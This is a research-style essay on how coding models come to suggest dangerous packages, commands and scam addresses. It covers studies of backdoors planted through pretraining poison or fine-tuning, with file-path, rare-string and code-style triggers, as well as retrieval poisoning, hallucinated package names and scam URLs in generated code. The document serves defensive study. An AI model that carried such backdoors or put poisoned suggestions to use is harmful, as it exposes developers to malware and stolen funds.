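|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
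| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it overstates what one developer would see in one answer. It also says something about how the payload recurs. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per try, the share of prompts with at least one payload would be

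1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The actual share was 10.5%, so the payload was concentrated in a small group of prompts, where it appeared in about 17% of tries. For the path trigger, the equivalent rate is about 55%. A payload with a 55% chance per run would appear in all of ten runs only about 0.3% of the time. In Spracklen and colleagues' test, 43% of the invented package names appeared in all ten. The settings differed, but a planted payload can evidently appear less consistently than an invented name.

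The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models that went through the same training never produced the payload, even with a trigger in the prompt. After the later training, the poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary terminal tasks. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from the test prompts, these models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of answers.

Poisoning didn't make the models less capable either. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After the later training, the models poisoned with declarations began their commands correctly in 67.2% of terminal tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Ordinary capability tests would therefore not reveal the backdoor. It shows up instead as a sharp difference in output between requests that contain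 the trigger and similar requests that don't.

The two triggers are harder to compare than these controls because they appeared in different kinds of request. The prompts with file paths asked the agent to set something up, which is naturally done by downloading and running a script. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues excluded download and installation requests. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the kind of request. The reported controls also don't include the same setup requests with "anthropic" removed from the path, so it is unclear how much the payload depended on that word.

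Testing the model right after pretraining could have missed the backdoor. With the path trigger and declarations, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try rate at that point ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. The rate averaged 92.0% after the model trained on example conversations, and the next two training stages barely changed it. The model seems to have needed the conversation format before it could use what it had learned from the poisoned data.

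The backdoor grew stronger with model size, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found for planted preferences. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Graf and colleagues drew each model's poison from only 40 questions and answers and used no trigger, while Hu and colleagues used widely varied documents and tied one fixed command to a trigger.

Smaller amounts of poison had much weaker effects. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload for 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. With 250 documents and the path trigger, it never did. These low-dose results come from single training runs, but they don't support applying Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents to this kind of attack. At Graf and colleagues' rate, planting half a million documents through comments would require trying roughly 370 million pages, though an attacker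 with their own websites might have an easier route.

### Coding style as a trigger

An attacker can avoid the web crawl by poisoning a finished model. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who takes an open coding model, fine-tunes it on poisoned examples and republishes it as safe and useful. The trigger is the layout of the developer's code. Many programmers use a formatter, which automatically arranges code in a standard style, and the main experiments used the style of a formatter called Yapf.

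In a 32-billion-parameter model poisoned to skip proper checks on user input, 94.9% of completions were vulnerable when the existing code was in Yapf style, and 3.2% when it was unformatted. On randomly chosen real programs, the rates were 46.8% and 1.4%. The attack was weaker for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. The rates for SQL injection were 67.2% and 25.3% on the main test, and the attack almost never worked on the randomly chosen programs.

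A developer whose editor runs Yapf on every file would always supply the trigger, so this backdoor would seem to have none. A colleague who pasted in the same code unformatted could get a safe answer. That difference would be suspicious but not conclusive, because formatting also affects clean models. When Tran and colleagues tested the original model for a flaw that exposes private files, 15.7% of its completions were vulnerable with Yapf formatting and 29.3% without it.

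Unlike Hu and colleagues' models, these got worse at coding. The original model solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. Someone who could compare a republished model with the original might notice the drop, though ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model worse at some tasks.

### What researchers have not shown

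None of these studies poisoned a frontier-size model from the start of its training. Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that produce gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues tested backdoors that produce commands in models of up to 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three sizes, and their results varied widely between runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the path trigger's 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Many companies also give more weight to high-quality text in a stage between pretraining and later training, and Hu and colleagues don't know how that stage would affect a backdoor.

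They also planted only a fixed command. A subtle flaw that the model writes differently for each codebase would be more worrying, and they leave open whether pretraining poison could produce one that lasts. Tran and colleagues' models do fit vulnerable code to the program around it, but the researchers used more than 13,000 purpose-built examples for each weakness and controlled the whole fine-tuning process, which an attacker who can only publish web pages cannot do.

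The payloads in these experiments were gibberish, preferences, commands and unsafe code, not nonexistent packages. Hu and colleagues' command is probably the closest comparison, because a package name is also a short fixed string. But their command depended on a trigger, and a planted package name would have to appear without one if the model is to suggest it in answer to ordinary questions. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that later training can remove much of the effect of poisoning. It may remove less where there is little honest text to counter the poison, as with the fake pump.fun documentation.

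## Errors and scams that models copy from the web

The web contains many wrong package names and fraudulent addresses that nobody wrote with models in mind. A model can learn them the same way it learns deliberately planted text, and some spread in ways that later look like an attack.

### A command mistaken for a package

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, makes the Python package `huggingface_hub`. The package includes `huggingface-cli`, a command people use to log in or download files. According to Hugging Face's guide *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, users install the command with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. In late 2023, models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli` instead, although PyPI had no package with that name.

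People can easily make this mistake without a model's help. Someone who often types `huggingface-cli login` might assume that the package has the same name. It does on Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux (Homebrew, *brew install huggingface-cli*). Models may have learned the wrong name from people who made this mistake, or derived it from the command in the same way.

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security came across the package name huggingface-cli while asking four models 47,803 "how to" questions about five programming languages. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that the share of answers with nonexistent packages ranged from 22.2% for GPT-3.5 to 64.5% for Gemini Pro, even though the prompt told the models to admit when they didn't know. All four models produced the same 215 nonexistent names. Lanyado did not report searching any training data for huggingface-cli,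 so it is unclear whether the models invented or copied it.

In December 2023, Lanyado uploaded an empty package named huggingface-cli to PyPI. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name, blabladsa123, to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. Within three months, huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. A later account, *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, gives a figure of more than 15,000 for about the same period.

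By February 2024, Alibaba was telling users of its GraphTranslator project to install huggingface-cli, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). Alibaba has since corrected the instructions.

SecurityWeek's *AI Hallucinated Packages Fool Unsuspecting Developers* attributes the 30,000 downloads to AI recommendations, but the experiment can't establish that. As *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* points out, the downloads could also have resulted from bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes. Similarly, whoever wrote Alibaba's instructions may have taken the command from a model, copied it from another person or guessed it.

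The experiment may have helped the error survive. Before December 2023, `pip install huggingface-cli` failed, so anyone who tested it would have noticed the mistake. After Lanyado registered the name, pip installed the empty package without an error. Many machine-learning libraries automatically install huggingface_hub, which provides the huggingface-cli command, so the command may also have worked, and Alibaba's instructions would then have seemed correct.

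The old instructions came from an honest, reputable source, but a model trained on them could still repeat the wrong name. Filtering out disreputable websites would not have prevented this.

### An invented name in 237 repositories

The origin of react-codeshift is clearer. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido searched npm and GitHub for commands that use npx, a tool that runs an npm package and downloads it first if necessary, and found some that named packages nobody had published. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that react-codeshift appeared in 237 GitHub repositories by 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name on npm to keep attackers from taking it.

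The name react-codeshift looks like a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which both rewrite JavaScript code automatically. Eriksen traced all 237 repositories to a single change to the wshobson/agents repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 agent skills, which are files of instructions for a coding agent on how to do a particular kind of task. Eriksen says a language model wrote them, apparently without human review. At least two of them included instructions to run react-codeshift.

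Most of the spread came from direct copying. About 100 of the repositories were forks (complete copies of another repository) that kept the file in its original place. One user copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Somebody translated it into Japanese, and somebody else replaced npx with a similar tool but kept the nonexistent package.

There is reasonable evidence that a model invented react-codeshift. The earliest known file appears to be a model's work, and the name fits a familiar pattern. This evidence doesn't identify the model, and Eriksen does not report asking a model for React code to see whether it would produce the name.

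On the day Eriksen registered react-codeshift, npm counted about 74 downloads, mostly by mirrors and security scanners. Over the next five days it counted 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Eriksen attributes these 12 downloads to agents following the skills, because other such packages usually get 60–100 downloads on the first day and none afterwards. That may be right, but download counts don't show who made each request, and a few people following the same instructions would produce similar numbers.

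If a developer has installed one of these skills, the agent could suggest react-codeshift repeatedly, whichever model it uses. The name would then be coming from the skill file in the model's context, and deleting the file should stop the suggestions unless the model also learned the name in training.

### How an invention can come to look planted

Public skill files can end up in training data like any other text on GitHub. An invented name could then pass from one model to another as follows:

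1. A model that lacks the right package name invents react-codeshift while writing a skill file.
2. Someone publishes the file without checking it, and other people copy it.
3. A crawler collects some of the copies. The filters keep them because the text is fluent and looks like ordinary documentation.
4. A later model trains on the copies and learns the name.
5. People publish code and tutorials that the later model wrote, which puts the name into new files with different wording.
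6. Someone notices that models keep suggesting the name and registers it.

The first two steps have happened with react-codeshift, and Eriksen registered the name before anyone had shown that a later model had learned it. The third step may be harder than it looks, because model makers often remove near-identical documents from their training data. That might reduce a hundred forks to one document, though the translation and any rewritten versions would be more likely to survive.

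The 237 repositories are not very comparable to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor, despite the similar numbers. Those documents each opened with different text and shared a rare trigger, whereas most of the react-codeshift files are plain copies.

Suppose a model released in 2027 keeps suggesting react-codeshift, and an investigator searches for the name. They would find the same command in hundreds of repositories under many accounts, including one account with more than 30 copies, and an npm package whose publisher has no connection to React. The investigator could easily conclude that someone had planted the name and then registered it to exploit people who installed the package.

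The history of the files suggests otherwise. They all go back to one change in October 2025, and the npm package appeared three months later. Late registration alone doesn't rule out poisoning, though, since a poisoner could wait until models repeat a planted name before registering it.

The loop also makes it harder to test whether models invent a name on their own. As with the names in the npm flood, the test needs a model whose training data ended before the name spread (here, before October 2025), and the prompt must not include web search results or skill files.

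### The fake Solana interface

Unlike these errors, a scam comes from a source that is hostile from the start. In November 2024, thieves took about $2,500 from a ChatGPT user. They exploited pump.fun's lack of an official API, which left developers who wanted to automate their trades looking for another service.

The thieves offered SolanaApis, a fake interface to Solana, the blockchain that pump.fun runs on. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, a report from the security company Netcraft, Rashid (2025) says that developers who used it were routing transactions to the attacker's wallet. In CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, Yu Xian, the founder of the security company SlowMist, says that someone registered the domain about two months before the loss.

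The thieves promoted SolanaApis with blog tutorials, forum questions and answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several fake GitHub accounts shared a project called Moonshot-Volume-Bot, which had the fake interface hidden in its code. The accounts had detailed biographies, profile pictures and believable programming histories. The documentation also used words a customer would use. Chen and colleagues point out that it offered a way to buy tokens from pump.fun on Solana, which closely matched the victim's request to ChatGPT.

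ChatGPT first wrote a script for Ethereum, a different blockchain. When the user corrected this, it wrote one with a legitimate Solana library. ChatGPT introduced the fake interface only after the user said the script had to buy tokens from pump.fun.

The new script sent the private key of the user's wallet to SolanaApis. Whoever has the key controls the wallet, so legitimate services never ask for it. Instead, the user's computer signs each transaction and sends them only the signature. The user ran the script with their main wallet, and the thieves then emptied it.

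The user reported the theft on 21 November. They also told GitHub about the fraudulent repository, and GitHub quickly removed it, according to heise online's German report *ChatGPT*. The scam continued under a new domain, which Chen and colleagues found in use in August 2025. In June 2025, the security company Gridinsoft (2025) recorded the new domain as about six months old, so the thieves seem to have replaced the old one soon after the theft became public.

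### Training data or web search?

ChatGPT probably found SolanaApis by searching the web, although Yu Xian and others described the theft as AI poisoning, and Chen and colleagues use it to introduce their study of scams in training data. CryptoSlate's editors noticed a "sources" section in a screenshot of the conversation, which suggests that ChatGPT had run a search before it answered. OpenAI had launched the search feature on 31 October, three weeks before the report of the theft, and ChatGPT could run a search without the user requesting one (*Introducing ChatGPT search*, 2024).

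The dates also suggest that the model found the domain through a search. If the thieves registered the domain around September 2024, a model could have learned about it only from data collected after that. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, had a training cutoff of November 2023. According to release notes reproduced in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025), OpenAI didn't extend the cutoff until January 2025, and the new cutoff of June 2024 was still too early.

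This argument depends on a registration date given by one security expert and on the user having chosen GPT-4o or a model with a similarly early cutoff. But the argument and the screenshot together make live context the more likely explanation. If so, the best-known example of a scam in AI-written code had a hostile source but did not involve training data. Later models could still have learned about SolanaApis from the same pages.

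### Were the thieves targeting models?

Netcraft and other security companies documented the fake interface and the material that promoted it, but their claims about its purpose are less certain. Rashid writes that the thieves built the GitHub accounts so that AI training pipelines would index them. CryptoSlate reports that Scam Sniffer, another security company, said a GitHub user called solanaapisdev had created repositories to manipulate AI models.

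The evidence fits thieves who were targeting people, models or both. Detailed profiles and dozens of repositories would also help deceive programmers, and neither company cites messages from the thieves or text useful only for influencing a model.

Rashid found at least five victims who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs of AI coding tools such as Cursor, which suggests that models may have spread the scam. But the use of an AI tool doesn't show where the malicious code came from, because someone can copy code from a GitHub repository and then use Cursor for the rest of the project.

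These projects also make it harder to tell honest sources from hostile ones. Their owners did not mean to deceive anyone, but a model could learn the thieves' address from their code just as well as from the original repositories.

Timing could be better evidence of intent. After the publicity in November 2024, the thieves had good reason to know that ChatGPT could send them victims. Anything they published after that is more likely to be deliberate poisoning than the earlier pages, though Rashid does not say when each account or tutorial appeared.

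### How Scam2Prompt tests models

The Solana theft was a single incident. Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to find out how often models put scam addresses in code when they aren't searching the web. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Chen and colleagues started with two lists of scam addresses, one of 187,555 entries and one of 119,828. Many of the sites had disappeared, but 28,570 pages were still online with readable text. They gave the address and text of each page to three language models, which wrote about 265,000 coding prompts related to the pages.

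GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for the prompts. Chen and colleagues extracted every web address from the code and submitted each one to three services that detect malicious sites. They counted a program as malicious if any service flagged any of its addresses, even if the rest of the code was harmless.

On average, 4.24% of the programs were malicious. This is the mean across 12 pairings of a model that wrote prompts with a model that wrote code, whose rates ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%. About 43,800 of roughly 1.06 million programs contained a flagged address. The main test used a temperature of 0. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of it at 0.8, the rates were between 4.19% and 5.09%, so the problem doesn't depend on a particular sampling setting.

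Some of the sites flagged in the models' code were missing from the two lists the researchers had started with. The researchers reported these sites to the maintainers of one list, who confirmed that 62 were scams and added them.

### Seven later models

Chen and colleagues next built a harder test, Innoc2Scam-bench, from the 3,150 prompts that had led all four models to produce malicious code. They took all 1,159 prompts that didn't name a known scam address or domain and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did. They then removed 182 that weren't genuine coding requests, such as questions about how to open an account, which left 1,377. Of these, 342 named a scam address or domain. About half of all the final prompts were about cryptocurrency and related services.

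Seven models released in 2025 produced malicious code for 12.9–47.3% of these prompts.

| Model | Blocked by a content filter | Malicious, all prompts | Malicious, prompts naming a scam address or domain | Malicious, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 12.9% | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 22.0% | 26.3% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 34.3% | 29.8% | 35.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1.3% | 43.4% | 42.4% | 43.7% |
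| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 44.4% | 42.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.2% | 45.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.9% | 47.3% | 42.7% | 48.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because its filter blocked so many requests. On the 637 prompts for which all seven models produced code, Gemini's rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These rates do not apply to ordinary coding requests. Chen and colleagues chose the 3,150 prompts because all four original models had responded to them with scam addresses, which happened with only 1.2% of the 265,000 prompts. A developer asking for everyday code should see scam addresses far less often. The 4.24% rate doesn't apply to everyday requests either, because every prompt in that test came from a scam page.

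Every prompt in the benchmark had made GPT-4o produce a malicious address in the main test of September 2025. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o again in November, 50.04% of them did so again. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime. Some of the drop could also come from choosing prompts that had failed in a single run, since hosted models can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0.

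### Guardrails and web search

Chen and colleagues also tested two defences on the benchmark. One was NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia software that uses a language model to decide whether text is safe. They added a category for scam addresses to its instructions, then used it to check the prompts and the malicious code. It flagged none of the prompts, which is reasonable because human reviewers had judged them to be ordinary requests. But it caught only 8 of the 3,441 malicious programs, and its detection rate ranged from 0 to 0.7% depending on which model had written the code.

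This is probably because a scam address can look like any other. The surrounding code may be well written and do exactly what the user requested, so a safety model without information about the site's reputation has little evidence that the code is harmful. Chen and colleagues conclude that software should check the addresses against lists of malicious sites before users receive the code.

In the other defence, GPT-4o had a web-search tool and instructions to refuse if any address in its code was unsafe. It refused 208 of the 1,377 requests, and the share of programs containing a malicious address fell from 50.04% to 29.41% (405 programs). In some failures the search found nothing about the site, and in others it returned evidence of a problem but GPT-4o used the address anyway.

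The test gave the model both a search tool and an instruction to check for danger, so the test can't show how much either one helped. In the Solana case, the model apparently found the scam through a search, so a search tool without a safety check might make matters worse.

### Did the models copy the addresses?

Chen and colleagues conclude that scams have contaminated training data on a large scale. They infer this from how often the models produced malicious addresses and how many malicious domains the models shared. Also, most possible web addresses lead nowhere, so when a model produces one that belongs to a real scam, the address was probably in its training data.

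Rashid's test of login addresses supports this to some extent. Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 family models where to log in to 50 well-known brands and collected 97 domains. Sixty-four belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or had no content, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. The models often gave wrong addresses, but none belonged to a scam.

The Scam2Prompt prompts make it much easier for a model to guess a scam's domain by luck. Chen and colleagues told the models that wrote the prompts to make them likely to lead a language model to a specific scam page, and to use several of the page's keywords, which often included the scam's name. A model that has no information about a fake trading service can still guess that the service's domain matches its name, just as the models in the GitHub experiment guessed that a project's owner had the same name as the project.

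Chen and colleagues' most detailed example shows how this could happen. The scam page advertised YoMix, a service for making bitcoins harder to trace, with its name written as a domain name. The resulting prompt was for a script that used the service's programming interface, and it included the name in the same form. All four original models gave addresses on that domain, which was different from the scam page's own domain.

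The rest of the address differed between models. Grok Code Fast 1, one of the later models, added a comment that the address was "assumed" and that the user should check it against the documentation. The domain was in the prompt and the rest was probably a guess, although the detection services were right to flag the address.

The same problem affects the 342 benchmark prompts that named a scam address or domain. A model can repeat an address from its prompt without having learned it in training. Of the 3,150 prompts that had caused all four models to fail, 63% named a scam address or domain, so the problem is probably worse in the larger test. Chen and colleagues do not report the 4.24% rate separately for prompts without such a name.

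The results on the other 1,035 benchmark prompts are more convincing. Six of the seven later models had a higher failure rate on these prompts than on those that named a scam address or domain, so copying an address from the prompt can't explain most of the failures. But a prompt can still contain the scam's brand name, and the model may be able to work out the domain from that.

The agreement between models has the same weakness. The four original models, made by three different companies, had 2,029 malicious domains in common, more than half of the 3,395 to 3,737 that each produced. Shared training data could explain this, but the models also answered the same prompts, so shared keywords could have led them to the same guesses. They had only 1,119 full addresses in common. We would expect this if the models took a domain from the brand name and made up the rest of the address, though a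 partial memory of a real address could have the same effect.

A comparison of three Gemma 3 models from Google provides some evidence that models copy scams from the web. On prompts that named a scam address or domain, the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters all had malicious rates of about 46%. On the other prompts, the smallest model's rate was 31.3%, compared with about 40% for the two larger ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's rate was lower because it failed at more coding tasks. It may also have memorized fewer scam addresses, which would explain why its rate was lower only when the prompt didn't supply one. A larger model could also be better at guessing, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

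The dates of the scam sites would provide a better test. A model can't have learned the address of a site that appeared after its training cutoff, so any such address must come from a guess, the prompt or a search. If h_before is the malicious rate for prompts based on older sites, and h_after is the rate for similar prompts based on newer ones, then

share of failures due to copying ≈ (h_before − h_after) / h_before

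If the rates were 4% for older sites and 1% for newer ones, for example, copying would account for about three-quarters of the failures on older sites. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison. The two groups would need to cover similar topics and have equally guessable names, and a domain's registration date might not show when the scam began.

Without that comparison, the 62 new scam sites are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues say the models had memorized these sites more than a year earlier, because their training data ended by August 2024, but this assumes that the models copied the addresses from that data. If a model guessed a domain from a brand name, the site could be much newer. The maintainers confirmed that the sites were malicious, but not how the models came to produce their addresses.

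Some of the addresses probably came from training data, since scam pages are common on the web and models memorise parts of their training data. The study doesn't establish how many, but it shows that a model can give a developer a dangerous address in answer to an ordinary request. The developer can lose money whether the model memorised the address or hallucinated it.

Chen and colleagues describe their findings as existing, "passive" poisoning of training data. Under the narrower definition, the poisoning is deliberate only if the scammers wanted to change what models do. The starting lists contain sites used to steal from people, including fake shops and trading platforms, and the test did not cover why their owners published them.

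## What repeated sampling of a model can show

Most people who get a bad suggestion from a model can't search its training data. They can only send more prompts and compare the answers. This often shows whether the suggestion comes from training or from something the model read while answering, and sometimes whether the model copied a name or invented it. It rarely shows whether anybody planted the name.

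The first step is to record exactly which model gave the answer. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the remaining steps. "Item" means the suspect package name, web address, command or code pattern.

| Step | Live context | Invention | Copying | Planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove live context | Item disappears | Item stays | Item stays | Item stays, unless the context held the trigger |
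| Repeat the request | Item recurs while the text is there | Item often recurs every time or never | Item recurs if the model learned it well | Anything from rare to constant |
| Lower the temperature | Little change | Item usually stays | Item usually stays | Item stays if it is the likeliest answer |
| Reword the request | Item stays if the software fetches the same text | Name may change to suit the new words | Same name for the same subject | Same item for the targeted subject, or only with a trigger |
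| Change one feature | Item may go if the software fetches different text | Usually little change if the meaning is the same | Item may go if the prompt looks less like the source | Sharp change if the feature was a trigger |
| Compare models | Any model given the text may agree | Agreement on easily guessed names | Agreement even on arbitrary strings | Same as copying |

### Recording the version

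Providers can update a hosted model without changing the name users type. In Churilov's April 2026 tests, the name deepseek-chat was supposed to refer to DeepSeek V3.2, but Churilov found the identifier deepseek-v4-flash in response data from the same period. An investigator who wrote down only "DeepSeek" could mistake a change of model for the effect of a new prompt. Investigators should record the identifier returned with each answer, the date, the full prompt, the temperature, any reasoning setting and the model's available tools.

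The item is also worth checking, since it may not be wrong. Python comes with a standard library of modules that need no installation, and a careless check will report them as missing packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes tests of eight models in which this mistake would have raised the measured hallucination rate in Python from 24.7% to 32.3%.

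### How live context can imitate training

The next step is to send the request in a new session with no search tool, project files, saved memory, custom instructions or agent skills. If the item disappears, the investigator can put these back one at a time to find the source. If it still appears, the model probably learned or invented it, although a provider may add instructions that users can't see.

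Removing everything at once can mislead, because the project may contain a trigger. One of Hu and colleagues' backdoors responded to a word in a file path, so it would seem to disappear if the files were removed. A better test removes the passage that mentions the item but keeps the file names and layout. Turning off search can also cause errors that the user never saw, because coding assistants often rely on search to find the right name.

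*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) shows that text added to a prompt can make a model behave much as if it had been trained to. Ye, Su and Qian studied software that searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. They planted text only in the documents and assumed that the models' training data was clean. Part of the planted text was a string of characters chosen to make a document rank higher in searches. The rest was a code comment recommending the attacker's package, for instance as a safer version of a popular one.

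The attacker in this experiment didn't know what users would ask. Ye and colleagues prepared the poisoned documents using 80% of the programming questions they had collected, and tested the attack on the other 20%. For a made-up package called matplotlib_safe, an average of 7.4 of the ten documents retrieved for each question were poisoned, although poisoned documents made up only 0.15% of the collection.

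All six hosted models then imported matplotlib_safe in at least some answers:

| Model | Answers importing matplotlib_safe |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.2% |

The six models recommended a Rust package called rsscraper at rates from 28.6% to 95.9%. Someone who asked all six through the same software would see products from three companies recommending the same obscure package, and might conclude that the companies had trained on the same poisoned pages. Rewording the questions wouldn't necessarily correct this mistake. When Ye and colleagues translated the questions, DeepSeek-V3's rate for matplotlib_safe rose to 35.5% in Chinese and 41.9% in French.

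The answers sometimes point to a recommendation in the prompt. Ye and colleagues, for example, saw code with comments such as "According to suggestions, we use xx library". But a model can follow planted advice without mentioning it, so the investigator still needs to run the request without the documents.

A criminal campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink used a similar lure. The attackers published working cryptocurrency packages on npm with confident, detailed documentation. These packages contained no malware, but installing one also installed a second package that stole passwords and wallet keys. On 28 February 2026, someone added one of the lures, @solana-launchpad/sdk, to an automated trading program called openpaw-graveyard. The commit lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author.

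ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to a North Korean group and thinks the documentation was meant to attract coding agents. That is plausible, but good documentation attracts people too, and a co-author line doesn't show whether the model or its user chose the package. Training is a less likely explanation, because the campaign's earliest known package dates from September 2025 and the model would have to have been trained on data from after the lure appeared. Asking the same version of Claude Opus for a suitable package, with no search tool, would help show whether training played a part.

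Live context can also be wrong without any attacker. Some websites publish llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* described a study of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, technology companies and other large firms. The researchers found 8,265 of these files, counting both llms.txt and a longer version called llms-full.txt. On 120 domains, the files pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

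The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that contacted them when installed. A system at a Fortune 500 company installed one within an hour, and a few dozen more installations followed. According to TechRadar, the unregistered names could have come from typos, renamed or abandoned packages, or documentation that a model had made up. An agent that consulted one of these files might recommend the same missing package every time because the company's own website names it.

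This is probably an uncommon cause of bad suggestions. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* reports that 97% of the llms.txt files on its customers' websites received no requests in May 2026. But even if no agent reads the files now, a later model could learn the missing names from archived copies, as it could from the react-codeshift skill files. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* examines such copies in its web archive.

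### What ten out of ten is worth

After ruling out live context, the investigator can send the same request ten or more times, each in a new session. If the suspect name appears in all ten answers, it could be a planted behaviour or an ordinary hallucination. In the ten-run test of 2024 models, 43% of nonexistent names appeared in all ten runs.

A likelihood ratio measures how much such a result should count. It is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under another:

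LR = P(ten out of ten | planted) / P(ten out of ten | not planted)

The top of this fraction can't exceed 1, because a planted name can't appear in more than 100% of answers. If the bottom is 0.43, then

LR ≤ 1 / 0.43 ≈ 2.3

A name that appears in all ten runs therefore favours poisoning over hallucination by at most about 2.3 to 1. A name that appears more than once in ten runs is weaker evidence, favouring poisoning by at most 1.7 to 1, because Spracklen and colleagues found that 58% of hallucinated names came back that often.

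The 43% figure suits this purpose in one respect. Spracklen and colleagues started with prompts that had already produced a nonexistent name, which is also where an investigator starts. They didn't separate invented names from honest errors that the models had copied, so the figure covers both. (It could also include planted names, but there is no sign that these were common.)

The 43% figure may be too high for newer models. It may also be too high for ordinary chat, because the test used a low temperature. If only 20% of ordinary names recurred every time, the limit would be 5 to 1. An investigator can replace the 43% with a better number by running the same test on other names that the suspect model invents.

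The real ratio could also be far below the limit, and perfect consistency can even be evidence against poisoning. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, for example, would produce ten out of ten only about 0.3% of the time, even on vulnerable prompts, so that result would favour an ordinary error by more than 100 to 1. Those figures come from one small model and are not a reliable guide to others.

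By the same reasoning, a name that appears in only some runs can be more suspicious than one that appears in all of them. Only 18% of the ordinary names appeared in one to nine of the ten runs, so a count in that range favours poisoning by up to 5.6 to 1. This limit is even less reliable, because a low temperature makes ordinary names more likely to appear in every run or in none. At normal settings, they probably fall within that range more often.

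### From a ratio to a probability

A likelihood ratio has to be combined with how likely poisoning was beforehand. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR

Nobody has measured what share of recurring bad names are planted. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 1 in 1,000, so the odds before the test are 1 to 999. A result of ten out of ten raises those odds to at most 2.3 to 999, a probability of about 0.23%.

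The next table repeats the calculation with other assumed shares. Its last column adds a second, stronger result, which is that the name disappears when the investigator changes one seemingly irrelevant detail of the prompt. This result is assumed to favour poisoning by 20 to 1, even after taking the ten runs into account. Both the shares and the 20-to-1 ratio are made up.

| Assumed share planted | After ten out of ten | After the second result as well |
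|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.23% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 84% |

Repetition makes little difference in any row, so it isn't a good reason to start suspecting poisoning. The second result matters much more, but whether it makes poisoning the more likely explanation still depends on the starting share.

It is easy to exaggerate the evidence by counting it more than once. Suppose that the investigator does four more batches of ten runs, and the name appears in every answer. Multiplying 2.3 by itself for all five batches gives about 68 to 1. This is wrong, because an invented name that appears in the first ten runs will probably appear in the next ten too. If the names that pass the first batch have a 99.9% chance of appearing in each later run, 96% of them will also appear in all of the next 40. The correct limit is then

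1 / (0.43 × 0.96) ≈ 2.4

So the extra 40 runs add almost no evidence. Rewording the prompt or testing other models has the same problem to a lesser degree. Five models that learned an error from the same tutorial are closer to one independent observation than to five.

### Varying temperature and wording

At temperature zero, the model always chooses its most likely token. If the name appears only at high temperatures, it was an unlikely choice, though a weakly planted name could behave the same way. A name that still appears at zero could be either planted or hallucinated, because ordinary hallucinations can persist there too. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, always choosing the most likely token lowered the average hallucination rate in Python only from 24.7% to 19.3%.

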